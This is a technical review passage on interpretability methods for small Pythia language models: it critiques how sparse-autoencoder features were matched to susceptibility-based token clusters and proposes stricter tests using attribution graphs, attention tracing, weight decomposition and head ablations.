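In Pythia-70M, the activation at each token position is a vector of 512 numbers. Each number usually varies with several unrelated properties of the text, so reading them individually explains little. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents many more properties than it has dimensions. Each property has its own direction in the 512-dimensional space, and only a few properties are present at any one position.

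An SAE is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a longer vector z:

z = ReLU( W_enc·(a − b_dec) + b_enc )

Its decoder then uses z to rebuild the original vector:

â = W_dec·z + b_dec

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec are the SAE's own weights. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The corresponding row of W_enc determines which activation vectors switch the feature on, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The standard training objective, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out, is to minimise the average of

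‖a − â‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of z)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most features end up inactive on most tokens. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the activations have only two dimensions and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, every entry of b_enc is −0.2, and b_dec is zero. The activation (2.0, 0.1) gives 1.8, −0.1 and −1.48 before the ReLU, so z is (1.8, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (1.8, 0). The first feature accounts for nearly all of the vector, and the SAE loses the rest.

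Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. The tokens on which a feature is active therefore form their own token group.

### The matching procedure

No SAE was available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used SAEs that other researchers had trained on the residual stream of Pythia-70M. They used layers 2, 3 and 4 because middle layers tend to have the most interpretable features. Each layer has 32,768 features, for a total of 98,304.

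1. Sample up to 30 of the cluster's tokens in context. Around each target token y, take a window of about 60 tokens, 30 on either side, and run Pythia-70M on the window alone.
2. Compute the activation of every feature at every position in the window.
3. For each feature, find the 90th percentile of its activations in the window, and use 0.1 instead if the percentile is lower than that. The feature counts as active on y if its activation there reaches this threshold.
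4. Rank the features by their average activation on the target tokens. Going down from the top of the ranking, the first feature that counts as active in at least 80% of the contexts is the cluster's match.
5. Draw 20 other clusters at random, take up to 30 contexts from each, and measure how often the same feature counts as active on their target tokens. This is the baseline.

Nearly all the matched features had baselines below 5%. One of the two worked cases, cluster C95, contains opening parentheses after function names in algebra problems. It matches a layer-3 feature that counts as active in 93.3% of the cluster's contexts (28 of 30) and 4.3% of baseline contexts. The other, C250, contains the answers "True" and "False" in mathematics problems. It matches a layer-4 feature that counts as active in 90% of the cluster's contexts and 0.2% of baseline contexts (about 1 in 600).

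In the main text, Gordon and colleagues require both the 80% figure and a low baseline for a match, but in the appendix they require only the 80% figure. Nearly all the baselines are low, so this difference can hardly have changed the total.

The threshold for "active" matters more, and it is easier to reach than the percentile rule suggests. If a feature is active on fewer than about six of the 60 tokens in a window, which is normal for a sparse feature, its 90th percentile is zero and the threshold drops to 0.1. The strongest activations in the published examples are 6.33 for C95 and 5.95 for C250, so an activation below 2% of the peak can count as active. Ranking by average activation helps somewhat, but a few large values can raise the average while the remaining contexts barely pass 0.1.

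### Shared tokens

Under these rules, an accidental match is very unlikely, even among about 50 million pairs of a cluster and a feature. A feature whose active positions are unrelated to the cluster would reach the top tenth of its window in about 3 of 30 contexts. The probability that it would do so in 24 or more is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Token identity is a much more serious alternative. A feature active on every "the" and on nothing else would match any cluster of "the" tokens, whatever had brought them together. Its baseline would also be low, at about 2.4% of the baseline tokens, because about a dozen of the 510 clusters consist of "the". A low baseline therefore rules out features that are active almost everywhere, but it does not distinguish a feature for a token from a feature for a particular use of that token. In the published list, nearly every cluster of "the" tokens does have a match.

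Match rates also differ sharply between kinds of clusters. About three dozen clusters have the category "bigram", which covers the second word of phrases like "United States" and "based on". All but five have a match (about 86%). Gordon and colleagues also list 18 clusters as examples of more abstract patterns. Most of these group different tokens that have the same role, such as variable names or the verbs after a subject. Only three of the 18 have a match. So the SAE comparison mostly confirms clusters that a table of word pairs could have found, and few of the abstract ones that make susceptibilities interesting.

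Several features match more than one cluster, and these cases show what a match may consist of.

| Feature | Clusters it matches |
|---|---|
| Layer 4, no. 18242 | "the" after "that"; "the" after "to"; two clusters of "the" at the start of a line |
| Layer 2, no. 1172 | Four clusters of "and" in lists and technical text |
| Layer 2, no. 30019 | Indentation of four spaces; indentation of eight spaces; two further clusters of indentation in code |
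| Layer 3, no. 1074 | "usepackage" in LaTeX; the variable v after "Let"; the letter D in a function name; "HOU/" in email addresses |
| Layer 4, no. 6666 | "pone" in journal references; "are" after "minutes"; ")?" at the end of a mathematics question; "00" in reference codes |

For "the" and "and", the feature and the clusters match on the token, but only the clusters divide its uses further, and the match is no evidence that those divisions are right. Features 1074 and 6666 are harder to explain because their clusters have no obvious common theme. The tokens all come from formulaic text, so these features may be active on boilerplate in general. The baseline would usually miss this, because a random draw of 20 of the 509 clusters includes any of the three other matching clusters only about 11% of the time.

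The indentation feature is better evidence. Four spaces and eight spaces are different tokens, so a feature that covers both must respond to more than the token itself. The same is true of the feature for "True" and "False", and of one that matches a cluster of "thus", "therefore" and "hence". Only one of three clusters made up of the article "an" has a matching feature, so at least some features distinguish between uses of a word, unless the two unmatched clusters fell just short of the threshold for a match.

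Repeating the whole search on random groups with the same token make-up as the clusters would give the match rate that token identity produces by itself. Gordon and colleagues did not report this baseline, so it is unclear whether 50.8% is far above it or close to it.

### The position at which the features are read

A transformer predicts each token from the activation at the previous position. If the target token y is at position p, the network predicts it from the activation at p − 1, before it has received y as input. The susceptibility of y concerns this prediction, because it is a covariance with the loss on y. The SAE activation in the comparison comes from position p, after the network has received y. Gordon and colleagues define it in their appendix as the feature's activation "at the target token position".

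A match therefore shows that the network represents y distinctively after reading it. It doesn't show whether the network used that representation to predict y, and the network could not have done so at that position. After Pythia-70M reads "True" in a mathematics problem, it predicts the next token, which is usually a newline. The feature that matches C250 is active at this point, so if it helps with any prediction there, it helps to predict the newline. In the susceptibility data, newlines after "True" and "False" form a separate cluster, C290, which has its own match.

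Reading the activation at y also makes token identity a stronger explanation. The residual stream at that position contains the token's own embedding (the vector that represents it at the input), so a feature can detect the token with very little computation. One position earlier, a feature for C95 would have to be active on function names like f or g and indicate that a parenthesis should come next.

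A susceptibility depends on both the context x and the token y. So does the activation at the position of y, whereas the activation at p − 1 depends only on x. The position of y is therefore a reasonable choice for checking whether two methods sort tokens in context alike, but the wrong one for checking whether they agree on how the network makes a prediction.

Separately, Pythia-70M received at most 30 tokens before y, while the susceptibilities used the full context. The SAE features therefore could not reflect an opening tag 50 tokens before its closing tag, or the first copy of a repeated phrase if it fell outside that window. This matters less for clusters that depend on one or two preceding tokens. But the comparison could not have been calibrated on induction, the one group with a well-established circuit, and none of the 510 cluster labels describes repeated phrases anyway.

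### Two different networks

The clusters come from Pythia-14M and the features from Pythia-70M. Gordon and colleagues justify comparing them by noting that the Pythia-14M clusters keep a low conductance in the larger models. This supports the idea that both networks respond to the same patterns in the data, but it cannot show that they do so with similar internal structure.

If a cluster in one model matches a feature in the other, both most likely reflect a regularity in the Pile, on which both models trained. The match is useful evidence that a network responds to a pattern, but it provides little information about which parts of Pythia-14M are involved. If a cluster has no match, the difference between the models is another possible reason.

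### Clusters without a match

Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the match rate. Several SAE features are usually active on any token, each representing a different aspect of it, but the clustering procedure assigns the token to only one cluster. A token that follows several patterns may therefore match a feature for one pattern and lie in a cluster for another. They conclude that the comparison supports consistency between the methods but does not establish a one-to-one correspondence. In the abstract, which is the same on the ICML 2026 page, they are less guarded and present the 50% figure as validation that both methods recover similar structure.

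The 251 clusters without a match need not be spurious. Several features may each cover part of a cluster. This is likely for clusters with many different tokens, since an SAE may have a separate feature for each token and none for the whole cluster. The relevant feature may also be in a layer outside 2 to 4, or missing from the SAE. A cluster could narrowly miss the cutoff because of sampling. If a feature is active on exactly 80% of a cluster's tokens, a random sample of 30 contexts reaches the 80% cutoff only about 61% of the time. If it is active on 70%, the cluster still gets a match about 16% of the time.

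Clusters C81 and C95 have almost identical labels, since both contain opening parentheses after function names in mathematics problems. C95 and a third cluster with a similar label, C349, match the same SAE feature, but C81 has no match. The SAE may pick up a distinction that the labels miss, or the feature may have been active on 23 of C81's 30 sampled tokens, one short of the 24 needed for a match. Gordon and colleagues published activation frequencies only for the matched features. The frequency of the best feature for each unmatched cluster would show how many clusters narrowly missed the threshold.

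Among the groups with no known circuit, the matches are uneven. Closing parentheses after the letter in a multiple-choice option have a match, as do closing braces in code and some HTML closing brackets. Closing parentheses after numbers, citations and mathematical expressions have none. None of the five clusters of closing quotation marks has a match, although these marks gave the clearest contrast between the posterior samples and Gaussian noise. Indentation clusters often have a match, but many clusters of line breaks in ordinary text do not. The comparison provides almost no evidence about word pieces, because few clusters consist of them and the closest ones, such as capital letters in names and strings of encoded data, all lack a match.

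### How reliable the features are

A match between a token group and an SAE feature is only as informative as the feature. Research since 2025 has found several ways in which SAE features fall short of a fixed list of what a network represents.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether a feature is active on all the text it should cover. They gave 15 passages that activated a feature to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. In a large SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human annotators, who didn't know which passages had failed to activate the feature, rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable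 from the feature's real examples, against 83% of passages that had activated it. The failures were therefore due to the features rather than the passages.

Insensitive features would fail the 80% rule even if they represented a cluster's pattern. Average sensitivity was between 0.85 and 0.94 for the Gemma-2-2B SAEs, which suggests that insensitive features explain only a minority of the unmatched clusters. The share may be larger for the SAEs in the cluster comparison because they use a plain ReLU, which Tian and colleagues found was consistently among the least sensitive types. They also excluded features that were rare or that stopped activating on shortened passages, so their averages are weak evidence about features that need a long context.

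The other problem is that features can look meaningful without reflecting anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature and tested how well the description identified the tokens on which the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

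The features of the random networks were mostly active on one token or a handful of tokens, in both early and late layers. In the trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens. Random networks preserve enough of the input for an SAE to find detectors for individual tokens, and such a detector is enough to match a single-token cluster. The gap between random and trained networks was wider for Pythia-70M, the model in the cluster comparison, than for the larger models. Heap and colleagues did not compare features with susceptibility clusters, so how often a random Pythia-70M would match them has yet to be measured.

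Korznikov and colleagues made parts of the SAE itself random. In one version they fixed the encoder directions at their random starting values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. In others they fixed the decoder directions or let them move only slightly. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which tests how well individual features pick out a given concept. Finding a feature for a cluster is much like sparse probing, so an SAE may also do well at it with little learning.

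They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions common and most rare, as in real networks. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common, yet explained 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. If SAEs trained on real networks behave the same way, a cluster that reflects a rare pattern may lack a match because the SAE never found a feature for it.

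The features an SAE finds also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights and matched their features by the similarity of their encoder and decoder directions. On one layer of Pythia-160M, with the same number of features per layer as in the cluster comparison, 42% of the features had a close counterpart. On Llama 3 8B, 30% did. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

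Two details make this less worrying for the cluster comparison. These figures come from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token, and ReLU SAEs trained with the activity penalty agreed more with one another. Very rare features were the least likely to recur across SAEs, and many clusters consist of very common tokens, so another SAE would probably reproduce a match for "the" or "and". The absence of a match is less stable, because a feature missing from one SAE may well appear in the next, and some of the features that Paulo and Belrose found in only one SAE had clear and accurate descriptions.

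### A stricter comparison

A better test would address the networks, the position and the tokens together. Most of the material for it already exists.

1. Use the same network for both methods. Gordon and colleagues found 254 clusters in Pythia-70M itself, and these could go straight into a comparison with the existing SAEs. The alternative is to train an SAE on Pythia-14M. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a network more than a hundred times larger.
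2. Read the features at p − 1, where the network predicts y, and give it the full context.
3. Choose the matching feature on one half of the cluster's tokens and measure its activation frequency on the other half. The published procedure uses the same 30 contexts for both.
4. Build control groups with the same tokens as the cluster and, where possible, the same preceding tokens, and repeat the entire search on each.
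5. Repeat everything with several SAEs from different random starts, and with an SAE trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

The match rate would probably fall. Before the network has read y, it may represent the likely next tokens more diffusely, and a single feature might not cover every context in a cluster. The useful figure is the difference between the match rates for the clusters and for their controls. Match rates of 30% for clusters and 5% for controls would be stronger evidence than a rate of 50.8% with no controls.

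The control groups should also be used to check whether a feature is specific to its cluster. If a cluster of closing parentheses and its control group match different features, the cluster's feature should be active much less often on the control group. Measuring this for each cluster would replace the baseline from 20 random clusters with a test that the clusters could realistically fail. It would also show whether features such as no. 18242 respond only to the token itself, since a feature for "the" would be equally active on both groups.

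### Removing a matched feature

Even a well-controlled match only shows that two descriptions of the network agree. To find out whether a feature helps to predict the tokens in a cluster, a researcher can remove it and measure the damage. The decoder makes this simple, because the reconstruction is a sum with one term for each active feature. If z_i is the activation of feature i and d_i its direction, the altered activation is

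a′ = a − z_i·d_i

The network then continues from a′ instead of a. The part of a that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in a′, so the SAE's errors do not add to the rise in loss. The researcher would make this change at p − 1 and record how much the loss on y rises.

A rise in loss would mean little by itself, since removing any active feature may disturb the prediction. The loss should rise more on the cluster's tokens than on matched control tokens where the feature is also active, and more than it does when a different feature of similar size is removed. For C95, removing the feature should make parentheses after function names harder to predict, with a smaller effect on parentheses elsewhere.

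Interference between features makes such a result harder to interpret. *Signal in the Noise* reports pairs of SAE features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small that have unrelated meanings but still interfere with each other. The study changes prompts, tokens, features and neurons and measures the shift in the network's next-token predictions. Because feature directions overlap, subtracting one feature also changes the activation of others. Damage to a cluster therefore does not prove that the removed feature represents the cluster's pattern. Testing several features with similar directions would show how specific the effect is. Conversely, if two features carry the same information, removing one may do no damage even though the network relies on both.

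The removal test concerns a direction in the residual stream and a susceptibility belongs to a component, but the encoder connects the two. Every earlier component adds its output to the residual stream, and the encoder is linear up to the ReLU, so a feature's value before the ReLU is exactly the sum of one contribution from each of these components and a constant. A researcher could average these contributions over a cluster and compare them with the cluster's average susceptibilities. If the heads that contribute most to the feature at p − 1 also had the most strongly negative susceptibilities, the two methods would agree about where the prediction comes from as well as about which tokens belong together. Attribution graphs extend this decomposition from one feature to many.

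## Attribution graphs and circuits built from groups

An attribution graph shows how features contributed to one another on a single prompt, from the input tokens to the predicted token. Nobody appears to have published one for a susceptibility cluster. The closest work is a study that built circuits for token clusters found by other methods.

### Making a graph for one prompt

An SAE feature describes an activation vector without showing how the network computed it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to trace computations. Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. In the paper's cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The paper trains these transcoders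 for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

Swapping every MLP for its transcoder changes the model's behaviour. With 10 million features, the altered 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded those easy for the original. Two adjustments make the altered model match the original exactly on a given prompt. The first adds back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. The second holds the attention patterns (how much each head takes from each earlier position) and the normalisation layers' scaling factors at their values on that prompt.

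The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own activation thresholds, so the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen heads. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a feature for an unclosed bracket has activation 2.0, a head takes 0.6 of its output from that position, and the vector it carries over lines up with the direction t reads with a strength of 2.5. The contribution is 2.0 × 0.6 × 2.5 = 3.0. If a comma feature adds 0.8, a feature for ordinary prose subtracts 0.5 and the correction terms add 0.4, the input to t is 3.7.

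The correction terms appear in the graph as error nodes. These feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so the 0.4 in the example is left unexplained. In one of the example graphs, features and input tokens supplied 80% of what the nodes received, weighted by importance. Only 61% of the influence on the output began at the prompt tokens, and the rest began at error nodes.

Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output along all paths and discard the weakest nodes. Their default setting removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

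Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku's completion of "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote the answer directly. The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested these paths in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

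Broader checks gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature in the real model. A disturbance had similar effects in the two models one layer later, but the effects diverged widely over many layers. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

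### Circuits for clusters found automatically

A cluster in Pythia-14M has 976 tokens on average, each with its own context, so it would have hundreds of graphs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to summarise many contexts in one circuit. The work used Pythia-70M, with SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer.

Marks and colleagues found their clusters with variants of a method from Michaud and colleagues, who were looking for "quanta", the separate skills they suppose a model learns during training. The original method computes the gradient of the loss on each token with respect to the weights, and groups tokens whose gradients point in similar directions. Like susceptibilities, these gradients measure how a token's loss responds to changes in the weights. Marks and colleagues also tried clustering by activations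 and by the estimated effects of features.

They kept only tokens to which the model gave a probability above 90% or 74% (a loss below 0.1 or 0.3), depending on the experiment. They also dropped any token that had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the text, because tokens predicted by induction would otherwise have filled the sample. Susceptibility clusters aren't filtered this way, so they may contain many tokens that the model predicts badly.

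For each feature, they then estimated

effect = (loss on y with the feature set to zero) − (loss on y)

Measuring this for every feature would take too long, so they approximated it from gradients at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. These gradients pass through the attention patterns, so the estimate includes a feature's influence on where heads attend. They summed each feature's effects over all positions in a context, averaged over the contexts in the cluster, and kept the features above a threshold. They selected edges between features similarly and kept SAE errors as nodes.

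To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, such as the difference in log probability between "is" and "are", C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the model. On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, circuits of fewer than 100 features and error nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas circuits of individual neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. These scores cover only layer 2 onwards, because early layers mostly handle specific words that may not recur in the test sentences. The average includes a weak case, agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like … does"), where a circuit of 86 nodes scored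 only 0.21.

All these numbers come from agreement tasks with templated sentences. Marks and colleagues produced circuits for thousands of automatically found clusters but gave no faithfulness scores for those circuits, and they call evaluating the clusters and circuits an important open problem.

In two of the clusters they examined closely, the circuits showed two mechanisms where there had seemed to be one. In cluster 475, the next token is "to" before a verb. One set of features promotes "to" after words such as "excited", and another promotes it after the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". In cluster 382, the next token continues a numbered sequence. The circuits contain general features for counting upwards and narrow induction features that detect patterns like "A3 … A". These induction features passed the filter because "A" had previously been followed by 3, not 4.

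The same could happen with susceptibilities. A cluster of closing brackets could include some that the network predicts from a matching opening bracket and others that it predicts from a familiar phrase, if both predictions depend on the same heads. One circuit can also serve several groups. For example, the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share over 85% of their features.

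### A procedure for a susceptibility cluster

Averaging over a whole cluster hides mixtures like these, so a susceptibility cluster should have a separate graph for each prompt first.

1. Split the cluster in half at random. Draw about 50 contexts from one half and keep the other for the final test.
2. Choose matched control tokens for every context.
3. Build a graph for each context and control, tracing back from the prediction of y at the position before it. Record how many graphs error nodes dominate, and report that number instead of quietly dropping those prompts.
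4. Merge features that play the same role, using a rule fixed in advance and applied equally to the controls.
5. Measure the overlap between every pair of graphs, both within the cluster and between the cluster and its controls.
6. Suppress the features common to the cluster in the real model, on the held-out half and on fresh controls, and compare the rise in loss.

Merging features is necessary because they are often narrower than the pattern of interest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. They usually group related features by hand, and none of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that saves some of this work. Hand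 grouping is risky here because an analyst who knows which prompts belong to the cluster can easily make those prompts' graphs look alike.

The influence scores in each graph are first scaled to shares that add up to 1. The overlap between two graphs is then the sum of the smaller share for each feature. If three features have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on one prompt and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 on another, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. Features that promote the token y will appear in the controls too, so a high overlap within the cluster means little unless it clearly exceeds the overlap with the controls.

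If a cluster's prompts divide into two blocks, with high overlap within each and low overlap between them, the cluster probably combines two mechanisms, like cluster 475. Graphs can also be compared across clusters. Gordon and colleagues found networks of linked clusters in HTML and code, and suggested that these correspond to interacting structure in the model. If so, the graphs for an opening tag and its closing tag should share features.

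The final step should let the attention patterns change in response to the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues kept them fixed in their tests, which could understate the damage if the suppressed features affect where heads attend. With 50 contexts and 50 controls per cluster, the 254 clusters of Pythia-70M would require 25,400 graphs. A first study could use a dozen clusters, including some of the closing-bracket and line-break clusters that had no matching SAE feature.

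### What the frozen attention patterns leave out

In the invented bracket example, the head took 0.6 of its output from the position of the opening bracket. A standard attribution graph uses that number but does not show where it comes from. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects in such a graph are exact but leave out how features change the attention patterns.

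Attribution graphs don't show why a head attended to a particular token, and induction is one of the cases where this matters most. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" straight to the output. The graph leaves out the important step, which is that a head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission made the graphs essentially useless.

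This is a serious limitation for susceptibilities, which researchers have mostly studied on attention heads. The 3-million-parameter model of Baker and colleagues has no MLPs, so a transcoder would have nothing to replace. Its attribution graph would contain only tokens and outputs joined by frozen heads. The standard method therefore can't be calibrated on induction, the one group with a known circuit in that model.

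Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. A head's score for attending from one position to another is a product of the two activation vectors and a fixed matrix W_QK. If each vector is a sum of SAE features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

score = Σ a(i)·b(j)·(d(i)ᵀ W_QK d(j)) + terms with biases and errors

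The activations a(i) are at the attending position, the activations b(j) are at the position it may attend to, and d(i) and d(j) are the features' directions.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovered both steps of induction. Some heads copy the fact that the previous word was "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Others, at the second "Aunt", look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the features for names of aunts and uncles on "Sally", but only inside the attention computation of 3% to 10% of the heads. Haiku stopped completing the repetition and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

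They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. A researcher who compares a cluster's susceptibilities with the heads' contributions to a single SAE feature could use these figures to make the same comparison for a whole graph. If the ranking of heads by susceptibility matched the ranking by contribution no better for the cluster than for its controls, the cluster would give little information about which heads make the prediction.

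The extension uses SAEs on the residual stream, so contributions through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. It explains the attention score for each position but not the softmax across positions that turns scores into attention. Pythia also rotates the query and key vectors according to their positions before comparing them, so the formula would need an extra term for the distance between tokens.

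Other researchers have tackled the same problem in different ways.

- *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with many small, sparsely active heads. Combined with transcoders on a two-layer transformer, these produced a clear graph for induction, although the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour. The same study trained these replacements on Pythia-160M, which has 311 susceptibility clusters.
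- *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides a head's matching space into interpretable parts and measures how much of each attention score they leave unexplained.
- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of a connection between two features then takes 3.4 times fewer heads on average. This changes the weights, so the susceptibilities would have to come from the altered model.

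### Which models could be used

The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* builds these graphs and runs the interventions, but only for models that already have transcoders. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), the paper about it, reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, so the Pythia models with published clusters are small enough. The likely obstacle is a lack of transcoders. Pythia-14M did not have SAEs when Gordon and colleagues needed them, so it probably has no transcoders either.

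A first study could avoid transcoders entirely by using the SAEs that Marks and colleagues released for Pythia-70M, the same model in which Gordon and colleagues found clusters. Marks and colleagues' code builds a circuit from any list of contexts. Another option is to use the MLP neurons themselves as nodes, which requires no extra training, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoders on all their measures. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that, at the usual sparsity levels, only one of two families of transcoders beat neurons on the replacement score (the measure that was 61% in the earlier example).

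### Graphs made from pieces of the weights

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026) built graphs whose nodes are pieces of a network's weights, which susceptibilities also concern. They split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple matrices called subcomponents, each reading from one direction and writing to another. About 10,000 subcomponents are in use, of which about 205 are needed at any one position.

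A piece counts as unnecessary on a token only if the prediction stays nearly unchanged when the piece is removed, wholly or partly, in any combination with the other unnecessary pieces. Checking every combination is impossible, so the training procedure searches for the most damaging ones. This test is much stricter than removing all the unnecessary pieces together, because two pieces may cancel each other out, so that removing both has little effect but removing only one changes the prediction.

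Braun and colleagues show the difference on the prompt "The princess lost", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They compared a graph that had to survive the search for damaging combinations with one that only had to predict "her" with everything outside it switched off.

| Condition | Graph with 6 subcomponents | Graph with 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
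| Random partial removal of the rest | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Most damaging removal found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece graph is easy to interpret and predicts "her" more confidently than the full model, but it leaves out many pieces that the prediction depends on. Braun and colleagues think this problem affects much of the literature on circuits. It would apply to the faithfulness scores of Marks and colleagues, which come from replacing everything outside the circuit at once. The search can also be too strict. With 160 steps or more, it breaks even the full decomposition, so researchers have to decide how much robustness is reasonable to require.

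The 150-piece graph shares 95 pieces (about 63%) at the same positions with the graph for "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his". The shared pieces include those that detect the verb "lost" and promote a pronoun. Control tokens are needed because graphs for prompts with different answers can overlap this much.

One example concerns brackets. After "< u , v" the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547, and the graph has 158 subcomponents. Removing either of two subcomponents from the real model lowers the probability to 0.158 or 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other closing symbols, so these two subcomponents mainly determine which kind of bracket to close.

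Most of the attention subcomponents in the layer they studied spread across several heads. Even attending to the previous token, a common behaviour, depends on one pair of subcomponents that acts in several heads. If Pythia is similar, a column of the susceptibility table, which usually stands for a whole head, may combine several mechanisms, and one mechanism may appear in several columns. A token group could then show no small set of responsible heads, as Wang and colleagues found for spacing tokens, and still have a precise mechanism.

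A researcher could combine the two methods by computing susceptibilities for this 67-million-parameter model. It has 24 heads and four MLPs, fewer components than Pythia-14M, and was trained on a subset of the same Pile data. The researcher could cluster its tokens by their susceptibilities to whole heads, then check whether tokens in a cluster depend on the same subcomponents more often than their matched controls do. The bracket example would be a good place to start because the relevant parts are already known.

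## Ablation, patching and retraining on altered data

Supporting the claim that a shared set of components handles a token group requires an intervention. A researcher can replace a component's output in the trained network and measure how much its predictions worsen, or retrain the network on data in which the group is rarer or more common. Researchers have used retraining to test the induction, spacing and delimiter groups. Nobody appears to have published an ablation test of a cluster found with susceptibilities, although the susceptibility method makes one easy to set up.

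### Choosing components and fixing the prediction

A component with a strongly negative susceptibility probably helps to predict the token, so the table can suggest which components to remove. Each component can be scored by the group's mean susceptibility minus that of the matched control tokens, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of the component's column. This score is a better guide than the raw values, which are dominated by the response that all the heads share.

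For a group with no known circuit, the test could run as follows.

1. Split the group and its controls in half. Compute the scores on one half and keep the other for the test.
2. Pick the components with the most negative scores, up to a number chosen beforehand, such as three heads out of 16.
3. Write down the prediction that removing these heads will raise the loss on the group by more than on the controls, together with the replacement value and the smallest difference that will count.
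4. Remove the heads one at a time and then all together, and record the change in loss on the held-out tokens and their controls.
5. Do the same with other sets of three heads from the same layers.

The 3-million-parameter model is small enough to test every set of heads with the same number from each layer as the chosen set. If the chosen set has one head from the first layer and two from the second, there are 8 × 28 = 224 such sets, and the chosen set should rank near the top. Removing the heads with the most positive scores is a separate test of the sign. It should raise the loss on the group by less than on the controls, or even lower it.

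Suppose the scores pick out heads A, B and C for a group of closing brackets. The table gives invented numbers for the rise in loss in nats, the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms.

| Heads removed | Rise on the group | Rise on the controls | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
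| Average of the other sets of three | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

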